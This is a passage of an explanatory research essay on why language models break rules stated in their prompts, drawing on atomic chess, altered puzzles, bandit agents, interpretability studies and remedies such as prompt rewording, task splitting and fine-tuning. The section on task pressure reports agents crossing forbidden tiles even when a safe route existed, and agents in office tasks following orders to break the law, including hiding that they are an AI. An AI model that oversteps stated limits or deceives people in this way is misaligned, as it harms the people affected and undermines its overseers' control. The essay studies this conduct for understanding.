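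The same comparison is possible for self-duels. One agent would read the rule and its reward, and another would see only records of self-duels and the rewards they earned. If only the second agent chose self-duels, the wording would be the obstacle, because the model would have shown that it could learn the rule from examples in its prompt.

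## Why a model can state a rule and still break it

A model can break a rule for several reasons, and only some of them involve an assumption from pretraining. So, contrary to premise 5, a model that acts against an instruction does not necessarily still hold its old assumption.

### Where a rule can get lost

To follow a stated rule, a model has to understand it, recall it at the right moment, apply it in its reasoning, and then take the action that the reasoning supports. Suppose a company tells its scheduling agent that its weeks start on Sunday, and an employee asks for a meeting on the first day of next week. The agent could book Monday because of a failure at any of these stages:

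| Stage | What goes wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The agent takes the rule to be about how the calendar looks on screen | Ask it which day comes first |
| Recall | It can answer that question, but the rule plays no part when it books the meeting | Repeat the rule just before the booking |
| Reasoning | It mentions the rule, then counts the days from Monday anyway | Read the reasoning |
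| Action | It concludes that the meeting should be on Sunday, then books Monday | Compare the reasoning with the tool call |

Premise 5 best fits a failure of understanding, because the agent never gave up its old assumption. It fits a failure of action least well, because the agent has reasoned its way to the right answer and what remains of the old assumption is at most a habit of producing a certain output. That habit still counts as a prior under the behavioural definition, but the instruction has changed what the model concludes.

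The dueling bandit transcripts show failures at the earlier stages. When the models answered that an arm can't duel itself, they hadn't accepted the rule, and when o1-preview left the self-duel out of its sums, it hadn't recalled it. Its chosen arms in that round did follow from its reasoning. The best evidence for failures of action comes from atomic chess.

### Atomic chess

In ordinary chess, a queen that takes an undefended pawn wins a pawn, but in atomic chess the capture also destroys the queen. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti gave models the same 200 positions under both sets of rules. They took half the positions from ordinary games and half from atomic games on the chess site Lichess, and kept only positions where the best ordinary move was a severe blunder under the atomic rules.

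The losses were 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules, which could simply mean that atomic chess is harder. The positions were identical under both sets of rules, but the best move in a position can be obvious under one set and obscure under the other. The unfiltered positions are better evidence against this explanation, because the effect was hidden there. If the models were just bad at atomic chess, they should have done clearly worse on those positions too.

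However, the filter also guarantees that every position contains a tempting and very serious mistake under atomic rules, with no equivalent under ordinary rules. Suppose a model chooses badly in 20% of positions under both sets of rules, and a bad choice lowers its chance of winning by 15 percentage points in ordinary chess and 45 in atomic chess. Its average loss is then 3 points in ordinary chess and 9 in atomic chess, three times as large, although it makes mistakes equally often.

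A mirrored test would address this. The models would play ordinary chess from positions where the best atomic move is a severe blunder. If they still lost little, the filter alone couldn't explain the gap. Counting how often the models' blunders were the exact moves that ordinary chess recommends would also help, since a weak player with no particular habit would spread its errors over many bad moves. Lack of practice is also hard to rule out. Atomic chess isn't obscure, since Lichess users played 4.9 million games of it in 2021, but models have probably seen far more ordinary chess.

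In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti found that performance collapsed when they removed the statement of the rule, so the models had been using it to avoid many mistakes. More reasoning reduced the losses under atomic rules but did not close the gap. They conclude that the models can partly use an explicit rule but often fail to account for its consequences when choosing a move.

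*Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, by Co and Konuganti, uses the term "unpropagated refutation" for the error of playing a move that the model has just shown to be bad. The paper identifies this error as the main way the models failed to turn correct conclusions about single moves into a good overall choice.

The evidence for this pattern comes from reading the models' reasoning, and some of the cases may not be failures of action. Chess players often reject a move, find that the alternatives are worse and return to it. Playing a refuted move counts as a failure of action only if the model had considered a better move and had not found a flaw in its refutation. The clearest cases would be positions where the model had already named a safe alternative.

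Atomic chess therefore gives premise 5 some support, because the habit of playing by ordinary chess rules is well documented and the filter targets it. But "the assumption has survived" is too simple a description, since a model that explains why a capture would blow up its own queen isn't assuming that ordinary rules apply.

### Recall and context inside the network

Research on a simpler conflict, in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in pretraining, may help explain how a network could produce the right conclusion and still make the wrong move.

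A transformer processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a block called the MLP processes the result. Each attention head and MLP adds its output to a running total, which is a list of numbers. After the last layer, the network converts this total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the outputs are added together, researchers can estimate how much each component raised or lowered a token's score.

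Suppose the prompt claims that the capital of Poland is London. The difference between the two cities' scores gives the odds between them:

log [p(London) / p(Warsaw)] = logit(London) − logit(Warsaw)

Suppose components that recall facts put Warsaw ahead by 3, and components that copy from the prompt put London ahead by 2. Warsaw then leads by 1 overall, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as London. Weakening recall or strengthening copying can reverse the result. These contributions add up like the prior and evidence described earlier, but they come from parts of a real network and needn't follow Bayes' rule.

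In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact from pretraining. They used 62,992 prompts, each containing a false statement about a country's capital followed by a question about what the capital is. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models whose pretraining data is public. The more often a country appeared in that data, the more often the model gave the true capital instead of the one in the prompt. Models also tended to disregard the prompt's answer when it was a frequently mentioned city such as Beijing, and to repeat it when it was a rarely mentioned one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia.

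Yu and colleagues then examined the 384 attention heads of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. One head mainly supported the remembered capital. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, which reverses and slightly weakens its effect, the model gave the prompt's city 88% of the time and the remembered one 4% of the time. Making the model favour the remembered answer was harder. The head promotes geographical information specifically, so it isn't a general switch between memory and prompt, and they warn that the mechanism doesn't necessarily generalise well.

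Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion weights, gave the remembered capital more often. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) extends this result to 31 models and more topics. Answers tend to come from memory more often when the model is larger or the name is more common, although model families differ a lot. Larger models followed the prompt more readily in the flipped-label experiment, but those prompts contained 16 demonstrations of each label, while the prompts here contained one false sentence. They also gave no indication of whether that sentence was reliable, so "Warsaw" may have been the better answer.

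*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) uses pairs of prompts with the same false statement and the same question. One prompt instructs the model to follow the statement and the other to follow its prior knowledge, so any difference between the network's internal states must come from the instruction. This setup is closer to the question of override because the prompt contains a rule about which source to use.

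Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced the conflict between a false statement in the prompt and a fact learned in pretraining through the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the false answer (here "Google") a higher probability than the true one ("Apple") in 96% of 10,000 such cases, even though it completed every sentence correctly when the false statement was left out. The false answer's score began to pull ahead after the fifth layer, and attention contributed more to its lead than the MLP blocks did.

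Unexpectedly, the heads that supported the true answer mostly attended to the false word in the prompt and lowered its score, instead of raising the score of "Apple". A model that appears to recall a fact strongly may therefore be suppressing a word in the prompt.

The 96% is weak evidence that GPT-2 follows instructions, because the second sentence repeats the first almost word for word. A model that only copies repeated text would also output "Google", even if the word "Redefine" had no effect on its output.

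These results are less clear in newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, but found that individual heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models may spread the conflict over many components, which would make it harder to locate or adjust.

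Most of this research concerns facts with a one-word answer that the network can recall or copy, whereas a model following a task rule has to work out what the rule implies for its next action. For example, "An arm may duel itself" contains no word that the agent could copy as its action. The agent has to identify the best arm from the record and then name that arm twice. In atomic chess, the model has to recalculate the board after every capture it considers.

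This difference may explain why models state rules more reliably than they follow them. A network can repeat a rule just by copying text from the prompt, but to follow the rule, it has to use it in a separate calculation. Copying could work perfectly while that calculation still relied on patterns learned in pretraining. The experiments with capitals and companies don't test this hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need to trace a rule such as "captures explode" through the network, once while the model explains the rule and once while it picks a move.

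### Does longer reasoning help?

A longer chain of thought gives a model more chances both to apply a rule and to reinterpret it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without extended reasoning on 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles.

One puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, which breed every month and whose number follows a well-known sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model read this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual sequence. Another prompt included a statement that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic exercise in moving discs between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

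To separate this from misunderstanding, Jang and colleagues had a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judge whether they reflected the altered conditions. The table shows the results for the puzzles:

| Model | Understood, without reasoning | Understood, with reasoning | Correct when understood, without reasoning | Correct when understood, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
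| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 96.3% | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2% | 97.4% | 74.2% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 80.0% | 97.3% | 66.2% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% | 94.1% | 70.1% | 69.4% |

With reasoning, the two Qwen models and DeepSeek understood the conditions more often but solved fewer of the puzzles they had understood. Gemini hardly changed, so reasoning doesn't always cause this drop.

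The judge's method may exaggerate the difference. The judge received only the first fifteen paragraphs of a response, which can contain the entire solution in a short answer but only the beginning of a long chain of thought. For short answers, it may therefore have been more likely to credit the model with understanding when the answer was right. But overall accuracy, which doesn't depend on the judge, also fell, from 64.5% to 38.0% for Qwen3-235B.

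Jang and colleagues also measured how the reasoning drifted. They compared each paragraph with the solutions to the original and altered problems, and calculated the share of paragraphs that were closer to the original solution. Accuracy changed little until this share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In wrong answers from reasoning models, the share tended to grow as the reasoning went on, so the rule was present at the start and lost later.

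In a further experiment, they stopped Qwen3-32B after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer at once. The altered and original problems, from an American mathematics competition called AIME, responded in opposite ways:

| Limit on reasoning | Accuracy on altered problems | Accuracy on original problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
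| No imposed limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

An extra condition can make a problem shorter to solve, which explains why 2,000 tokens were often enough for the altered problems. Shorter solutions don't explain why accuracy then fell with more tokens, but a drift towards the familiar solution does.

The altered AIME set has only 34 problems, and some of its answers may be wrong. A language model wrote the alterations, and OpenAI's o4-mini checked them before a person reviewed them. When o4-mini was tested on the finished problems, it solved only 19.1% of them. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, but the checker's low score is still a reason for caution about the exact figures.

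Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found that long reasoning neither helped nor hurt much. They collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese, mostly at primary school level, and changed a key phrase in each. In one problem, two cars start from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the solver must work out when they meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

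DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 86.5 out of 100 on the original problems to 22.7 on the altered ones, and o1's fell from 86.1 to 29.9. On the altered problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1 with long reasoning and 26.8 without it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 23.8 with it and 21.4 without it. Part of the drop occurred because Yan and colleagues picked original problems that leading models could already solve.

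A model might reasonably treat a small change to a famous problem as a typing error. To test this, Yan and colleagues added a sentence guaranteeing that the problems were correct and asking the model to follow their literal meaning. The average score gap between original and altered problems shrank only from 52.0 to 46.9 points. But o1's score on the altered problems rose from 29.9 to 41.0, so it probably made some of its mistakes by treating the changes as typing errors.

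Wording can also mislead. Yan and colleagues translate the altered car problem as cars that "travel in the opposite directions". That phrase could also reasonably describe two cars driving towards each other, although the Chinese original is clear.

These results seem to conflict with those for atomic chess, where more reasoning helped, and for shift ciphers, where o1-preview did far better than GPT-4. But a cipher or a chess position takes many steps to work out, and writing them down helps a model apply the altered rule throughout. The puzzle about an infertile pair of rabbits takes almost none. Once a model has the trivial answer, further reasoning can only confirm it or replace it, and the best-known alternative is the familiar solution. Reasoning should therefore help most when a model can't yet apply a rule, and least when the rule makes the answer look too easy.

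The self-duel has both features. Comparing the possible rewards takes a few steps, so reasoning should help with it. Accepting that a duel can have one participant takes no calculation, and a model might explain the oddity away in a long chain of thought. This would fit o1-preview's mixed results in the dueling bandit experiment. However, the puzzle results come from models released by spring 2025, and developers may have since trained newer models to avoid this fault.

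A model's written reasoning also may not determine its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes single steps from a model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. One question described a man with bladder cancer who develops ringing in his ears after chemotherapy. Claude Opus answered correctly in two steps and GPT-5.4 in five. Removing any one step left the answer unchanged, and the paper calls such steps "decorative".

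The label is slightly too strong. A model that knows which cancer drug damages hearing can answer from the question alone, and it can fill in a missing reasoning step from the remaining ones. Still, if a model can reach the same answer without the reasoning that seems to support it, it's less surprising that it can stick with a chess move despite reasoning that refutes it. A direct test would be to delete the refutation from the model's reasoning, or insert one against a different move, and see whether the model's choice changes.

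Some answers contain no reasoning to inspect. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 62% of the medical questions with a single token. When a one-token answer breaks a rule, an observer can't tell whether recall or reasoning failed.

### Pressure to finish the task

An agent may also break a rule because the rule conflicts with its goal. A programming agent told never to save code that fails its tests might save it anyway to complete a feature, even if it understands the rule correctly.

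*Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles* (Potham, 2025) tested this in a four-by-four grid where an agent had to reach a green square. The system prompt could include one of three rules, marked as the highest priority: never step on red tiles, never pick up the blue key, or always pick up the yellow ball before opening a door. In half of the layouts, the agent could reach the goal without breaking the rule. In the other half it couldn't, but the prompt allowed it to end its turn if the task was impossible. Six models each played every layout ten times with the rule and ten times without it.

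On average, models with a separate reasoning stage followed the rules more often. OpenAI's o4-mini followed them in every run and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking in 97% of runs, compared with 67% to 75% for the other four models. The difference may be due to the models' training in general, because these weren't matched pairs like those of Jang and colleagues.

The rule about red tiles caused the most trouble. Gemini 2.0 Flash broke it in all 40 of its runs, including 20 that had a safe route. In those 20, the model could have reached the goal without breaking the rule, so pressure from an impossible goal can't explain the breaches. A preference for the shorter route might explain some of them, and so might poor planning. On one layout with a simple detour, the rule reduced the average success rate from 80% to 14%, so most models had difficulty finding or following the safe route.

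An agent can also appear to obey a rule because it lacks the skill to break it. Llama 4 Scout kept the rule about the blue key in 95% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in only 30%, but Potham found that Scout often failed to pick up objects at all. Runs without the rule are therefore needed for comparison. If an agent leaves the blue key alone whether or not the rule is in its prompt, the rule hasn't changed its behaviour.

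All six models kept the rule about the yellow ball every time. Potham suggests that its positive wording ("always") may have helped. But this rule also sets the order of actions, while the other two each forbid an action. An agent that never managed to open a door would have kept it too. Testing the effect of wording would require giving models the same rule in both positive and negative wording.

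*Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 post from the Aithos Foundation, describes a larger test called LARA, a set of realistic simulated office tasks in which following an order would break European Union law. In one task, an executive tells an AI assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. A panel of language models judged the results.

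With no instruction about the law, the models avoided the illegal act in 31% of cases on average. The researchers then added the jurisdiction, an order to follow EU law, the relevant legal text and worked examples of the breaches to avoid, including the patterns in the test. Average compliance rose to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

A reader objected in the comments that the company had told the agents, in the same conversation, both to perform the illegal act and to obey the law, so they weren't breaking the law on their own initiative. Another reader replied that such contradictions are realistic, because a legal department and a marketing department may both contribute to a prompt. Both readers are right, but the objection limits what we can conclude from the result about pretraining, because the agents had to break one of the two instructions.

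Post-training probably strongly influences that choice. The researchers also checked how often each model did something its developer's usage policy forbids. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 2% of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79%. These figures are raw scores from the judging models, and the policies differ in precision, but pretraining on broadly similar text seems unlikely to produce a difference this large.

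To tell a contrary prior from task pressure, one can ask whether a rule opposes a habit and whether breaking it brings the agent closer to its goal:

| Test | Does the rule oppose a familiar habit? | Does breaking the rule help with the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic chess | Yes | No, it loses winning chances |
| Altered puzzles | Yes | No, it gives a wrong answer |
| Red tiles | Probably not | Yes, on some layouts |
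| LARA | Unclear | Yes, it carries out another instruction |
| Self-duel | Probably | It lowers the reward but yields information |

An experiment can then change one of the two conditions. If an agent stops crossing red tiles when it has a safe route of equal length, pressure was the likely cause. If it still crosses them, it may have lost track of the rule. To check for a contrary prior in atomic chess, one would choose positions where the same move is best under both atomic and standard rules.

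Pressure to earn the reward can't explain why the dueling bandit agents avoided the self-duel, which gave the highest reward, but an attempt to gather more information could. To test this, one could show the agent the result of a duel between Arm 5 and Arm 3 after every round, whichever arms it had picked. The agent could then choose the self-duel without losing information about the closest rival. If it still avoided the self-duel, a wrong assumption about duels would be a more likely explanation.

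## Ways to make a stated rule prevail

Each remedy also tests an explanation of why a model breaks a rule, as the experiments with demonstrations and longer reasoning did. For example, replacing a word in the prompt should help if that word misleads the model, but should make little difference if the model breaks the rule because it explores for too long. The remaining remedies range from rewriting the prompt to retraining the model.

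### Rewording the prompt

At least three phrases in the dueling bandit prompt could mislead an agent: "duel", "against each other" and the reward for "beating the best arm". A version with the same rewards but without these phrases might read:

```
Write the name of an option in slot A and in slot B.
You may write the same name in both.
Each slot scores its option's chance of winning a comparison
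with the best option. The best option has a 50% chance against
itself, so writing its name twice scores 1, the maximum.
```

This wording also includes the 50% that o1-preview left out of its sums. If an agent settled on one option after reading it, the original wording caused the problem, and restoring the three phrases one at a time would show which was responsible. Xia and colleagues tried emphasis, but that leaves all three phrases in place.

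Experiments on other tasks show that changing the symbols can make a large difference. The models Lim and Lim tested scored much higher when the answer options were labeled with numbers instead of letters. In Tong and colleagues' test with the wrong arithmetic signs, two Qwen3 models did better when the sign stayed the same across examples than when it changed.

Tong and colleagues also measured what happens as one instruction gradually turns into another. They gave a small Qwen3 model up to 32 examples of addition modulo 17, in which numbers start again from 0 after 16. They started with the instruction "Perform addition modulo 17" and, in steps of 5%, blended the numbers that represent it inside the network with those for the same sentence about subtraction. The log-probability of the correct sum changed fastest over the middle half of the blend, by 20.7 per unit of distance, compared with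 about 3.7 over the first quarter and 7.5 over the last.

Small departures from a familiar instruction had little effect, but beyond a certain point the model's answers became more than five times as sensitive to further changes. Rewording a real instruction may have similarly uneven effects, with several edits doing almost nothing and one changing how the model interprets the task. The comparison is loose because the blends don't correspond to actual words.

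It can also be hard to find a wording that works. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt of reasonable length will make a given model produce a given answer, even for a single question. This means no one knows a fast method that works in every case. The result concerns the worst case, and people often find a good prompt in minutes, but a few failed rewordings are weak evidence that no wording would work.

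### Splitting the task into familiar steps

Rewording can't help a model that has never learned the task. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give such a task zero probability after any prompt, but Tong and colleagues point out that a model may still be able to do it as a chain of tasks it knows. Suppose the unsupported task f† consists of K supported steps:

f†(x) = f_K−1(… f₁(f₀(x)))

At each step, software gives the model the current result and N examples of that step alone. Theorem 4.2 then limits the error in the probability of the final answer:

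error ≤ Σₖ [βₖ e^(−αₖN) + εₖ], summed over the K steps

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier bound for a single task, but each step has its own values. More examples make each step easier to identify but may not eliminate εₖ, the difference between the real model and an ideal reasoner. If the errors in three steps are 1%, 2% and 10%, the bound is 13%, most of it from the weakest step. A longer plan adds more terms, so it is better to split a task only as far as the model needs. The theorem assumes a plan is given and doesn't explain how a model would find one.

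To test this, Tong and colleagues trained five small transformers on three tasks modulo 17: add 1, double, and subtract 3. Done in that order, the tasks turn x into 2x − 1, which the networks never practised as a single task. Starting from 5, the results are 6, 12 and 9. A control plan also reached 2x − 1 in three steps, but its first two, "add 2" and "double, then subtract 2", were absent from training. Starting from 5, its results are 7, 12 and 9.

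| Examples in the prompt | Error when answering directly | Error with familiar steps | Error with unfamiliar steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 45.6% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 7.2% | 87.7% |
| 16 | 96.3% | 1.6% | 90.4% |
| 64 | 96.5% | 0.8% | 89.8% |

Writing down intermediate results was not enough, since the control plan included that too. Guessing would give an error of 94.1%, so the direct answers were slightly worse than guesses. This would happen if the networks fell back on the tasks they had trained on, because doubling x, for example, never gives 2x − 1. The networks' failure on "add 2" is less surprising given that they had trained on only three tasks. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues studied had to train on thousands of functions before they could handle new ones.

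Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.2 3B on six-digit addition and then asked it to add seven-digit numbers, such as 1,234,561 + 1,323,212. One plan split off the last digits, added 123,456 and 132,321, multiplied the result by 10 and added the 3 from the last column. The other split off the first digits and still required adding seven-digit numbers. The first plan, which used familiar steps, did much better than answering directly, while the second did worse. But the model had received 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the first plan and none for the second, so the difference reflects training as well as the way the problem was split.

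The self-duel splits into two steps that GPT-4 Turbo could probably do:

1. Name the best option.
2. Write that name in both slots.

Neither step requires the model to treat a duel between an option and itself as possible. If the model names the wrong option in 5% of rounds and copies the name wrongly in 1%, the chance of a wrong pair is at most 6%. In the easier set-up, if the naming errors all pick Arm 3, they add about 43 strong regret over 2,000 rounds, compared with 429 for always pairing Arm 5 with Arm 3.

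If the agent failed at the first step, its problem would be finding the best arm. If it succeeded at both steps, it had the necessary skills but had originally failed to understand or choose the self-duel. Success would not show that the agent could have worked out the steps itself, because the plan's author had already turned the rule into an action.

The plan also can't start in the first round, because an agent that always writes one name in both slots never compares anything. The agent needs a period of ordinary duels first. Someone or something has to decide when that period ends, and GPT-4 Turbo was bad at making that decision.

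### Handing the decision to a program

The simplest program waits until the model first picks the same arm for both sides of a duel (a self-duel), then repeats that choice for the rest of the run. This should help an agent that can find the best arm and sometimes accepts a self-duel, but doesn't stay with it. When Xia and colleagues tried the program on GPT-4 Turbo, it worked in most cases, so the model usually chose the best arm in its first self-duel. But on Transitive-Hard, the program sometimes committed the run to a worse arm.

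They attribute this to the model's "inherent sampling noise", meaning that chance rather than a plan determines when it first proposes a self-duel. At temperature 0, most of the randomness comes from the duel outcomes. In Transitive-Hard, the best arm beats the second-best only 55.6% of the time, so after 20 duels between them it will be behind in about 23% of cases. If the model proposes a self-duel then, it locks in the wrong arm and can't discover the mistake, because self-duels give no information. Locking in the second-best arm from the start adds 222 strong regret over 2,000 rounds, twice as much as pairing the best two arms throughout.

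Xia and colleagues designed LEAD, short for "LLM with Enhanced Algorithmic Dueling", to check the model's proposals before committing to one. Their version uses Interleaved Filter 2, an algorithm by Yue and colleagues that compares a current favourite with its rivals and drops arms that are clearly worse. It works as follows:

1. The program keeps a list of arms that could still be the best, and the model proposes two of them.
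2. The program plays a match between the two, which is a series of duels that ends when one arm is ahead with enough confidence or the match reaches its maximum length. If the model proposed the same arm twice, that arm goes through without a match.
3. The winner plays a match against each other arm on the list.
4. If the winner loses a match, the program stops trusting it, runs one round of Interleaved Filter 2 and asks the model for a new pair. If it wins them all, the program validates it in further matches and then commits to it.

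The model thus finds good arms quickly, while the program controls when exploration stops. Lucky early results alone can't make the system settle on an arm, as they could with the simpler patch.

Theorem 4.2 in the paper on LEAD (a different theorem from the one about steps) limits the regret. Let K be the number of arms, T the number of rounds and ε₁₂ the best arm's advantage over the second-best. Let T_LLM be the round after which the model's proposals always include the best arm. Then

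expected strong regret ≤ Õ(K log T / ε₁₂)

expected weak regret ≤ min{Õ(T_LLM + K log K / ε₁₂), Õ(K log T / ε₁₂)}

The symbol Õ leaves out constants and further powers of log T. Strong regret grows far more slowly than the number of rounds, even if every proposal is bad. It rises with the number of arms and falls as the best arm's advantage grows. Weak regret has the same upper limit, but if the model finds the best arm early, the limit is smaller and depends mainly on how long the model took to find it. The proof assumes that the arms have a consistent order, so it doesn't cover cases where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

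A further theorem shows why the program has to check the model. To keep weak regret below T_LLM in every case, an algorithm would have to accept the model's favourite arm immediately and keep it forever. If the model always favoured a bad arm, regret would then grow in proportion to T.

The guarantee is less useful over a short run. It lets a match last up to (16/ε₁₂²) log(K log T) duels, which is about 1,270 in the easier set-up, well over half of the 2,000 rounds. That limit also depends on ε₁₂, which a real user wouldn't know. In their experiments, Xia and colleagues instead limited matches to 50 duels, after trying 50, 100 and 200.

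With GPT-4 Turbo on Transitive-Easy, LEAD settled on the best arm within 2,000 rounds, while the strong regret of GPT-4 Turbo alone kept rising. With the best of three confidence settings, LEAD also had lower strong regret than all the standard algorithms it was compared with, but with the most cautious setting its regret was slightly higher than theirs. Choosing the settings by their results probably made LEAD look somewhat better than it would on a new problem. A false history had kept GPT-4 Turbo choosing among the worse arms, but it didn't do the same to LEAD, because the program forced comparisons with the other arms too.

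The rule prevails in LEAD because a person wrote it into the program. LEAD would work whether the model misread the rule, explored too much or forgot the self-duel, so its success doesn't show which of these caused the failure. In the test where the prompt told the model to minimise the reward, LEAD still earned close to the maximum. Xia and colleagues count this as robustness against a hostile prompt, but LEAD would also have failed to follow the instruction if a user had sincerely wanted the lowest reward.

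### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning should help when the model lacks a skill or has a habit that no prompt can overcome. Whether such cases exist is partly a mathematical question. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) studied it in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* by analysing methods more powerful than text prompting. Soft prompting puts trained lists of numbers in front of the input, where words would normally go, and prefix-tuning inserts such lists at every layer of the network. Any text prompt corresponds to some soft prompt, and any soft prompt to some prefix, so if no prefix can make the model do a task, no text prompt can either.

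An attention head divides its attention among the tokens in shares that add up to 100%. Suppose it gives 60% to one word of the question and 40% to another. If a prefix takes half of all the attention, the shares fall to 30% and 20%, but their ratio is still 3 to 2. The prefix can only add to the head's output and dilute the rest, while fine-tuning can change the ratio. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can elicit or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach a task that needs new attention patterns, even where fine-tuning the same number of parameters can.

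This applies to one layer with fixed inputs. In a deep network, a prefix changes the first layers' output, so attention in later layers can shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes substantially changed attention patterns in language models but still performed badly, which suggests that the fixed ratio isn't the main reason prefixes fail. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit for a single-layer transformer and extends the analysis to multi-layer ones.

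Yu and colleagues show by counting that ordinary text prompts of 100 tokens can't make a fixed model give every possible answer of 200 tokens, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows vastly more such answers than prompts. They also prove that a prompt has little effect on the average loss per token once the answer is long enough relative to the prompt. If the prompt is instead long enough relative to the question and answer, the model responds almost identically to different questions of the same length that end in the same token. These lengths depend on the model, and the theorems don't show that current models reach them in normal use. None of these limits rules out the self-duel, since the agents sometimes chose it with the original prompt.

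In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) explain that some sufficiently long prompt will lead an ideal Bayesian predictor to any single task to which pretraining gave a positive probability. A prompt may not be enough if the desired behavior is substantially new or a mixture of several tasks. They tested this with small networks trained to predict flips of coins with any chance of heads from 0 to 100%.

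First, they adapted the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six lists of numbers made the predictions optimal. No text prompt of six flips achieved this, although a much longer one should come very close. An ideal network gives heads a probability of 25% after six flips with one head, and 20.1% after 1,000 flips with 200 heads.

They then changed the target to a mixture, in which each sequence came from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin with equal chances. The table shows the ideal predictions after a run of heads, along with those of a perfectly pretrained network. The figures follow from Bayes' rule:

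| Heads in a row | Ideal for the two coins | Pretrained network, no prompt | Same network after a prompt of three heads and three tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 67% | 56% |
| 2 | 76% | 75% | 60% |
| 10 | 80% | 92% | 78% |

The ideal predictor moves quickly towards 80% and stops there. Without a prompt, the network overshoots because it also allows for coins that land heads 95% of the time. A balanced prompt reduces the overshoot but makes the network too slow at the start. In the experiment, no type of prefix reached the optimum, including soft prompts of 25 lists of numbers. Fine-tuning all the weights did, as did LoRA, a method that takes less compute and trains small additions to a transformer's weight matrices.

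Fine-tuning clearly succeeded here after prompting had failed, though in networks far smaller than a language model. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for a large model, since no one can list its pretraining tasks. The fine-tuned language model that Peng and colleagues tested also did better than prompted models, but those were different models, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

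If the agents gave the unusual reading of "duel" even a small probability, the self-duel meets the condition for a prompt to be enough. This is consistent with the failure of Xia and colleagues' prompt, because the condition guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists for an ideal predictor.

Fine-tuning an agent on recorded self-duels might well make it choose them consistently, but would reveal little about why it had avoided them, because the training could correct a misreading, a habit of exploring or a missing skill. A more informative test would fine-tune the model on ordinary text in which "duel" includes comparing a thing with itself, without any bandit problems. If the agent then settled on the best arm, the word's usual meaning was probably the obstacle. Both kinds of fine-tuning affect every later conversation and can worsen performance on other tasks, unless the developer keeps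 the original weights and switches between the two versions.

| Remedy | Cause it targets | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | Misleading or conflicting words | Lim and Lim: higher scores with number labels than with letters | Cheap to try, but a good wording may be hard to find |
| Add demonstrations | Wrong reading of the task | Wu and colleagues: smaller gaps on most changed-base sums | Someone must write correct examples; longer prompt |
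| Allow longer reasoning | Failure to work out what the rule implies | Co and Konuganti: smaller losses in atomic chess; Jang and colleagues: more errors on some altered puzzles | More computing time; reasoning can drift back to the usual rule |
| Split into familiar steps | A task the model can't do in one step | Tong and colleagues: error below 1%, against 96.5% for direct answers, in small networks | Someone must supply a good plan |
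| Lock in the first self-duel | Failure to stay with a choice | Xia and colleagues: worked in most cases with GPT-4 Turbo | Can fix the wrong arm permanently |
| Use LEAD | Poor decisions about when to stop exploring, whatever their cause | Xia and colleagues: settled on the best arm when GPT-4 Turbo alone did not | Needs an existing algorithm; the program ignores changes to the goal |
| Fine-tune the model | Missing skill or a habit no prompt overcomes | Genewein and colleagues: optimal on two coins after every prefix had failed | Needs training data and access to the weights; may harm other tasks |
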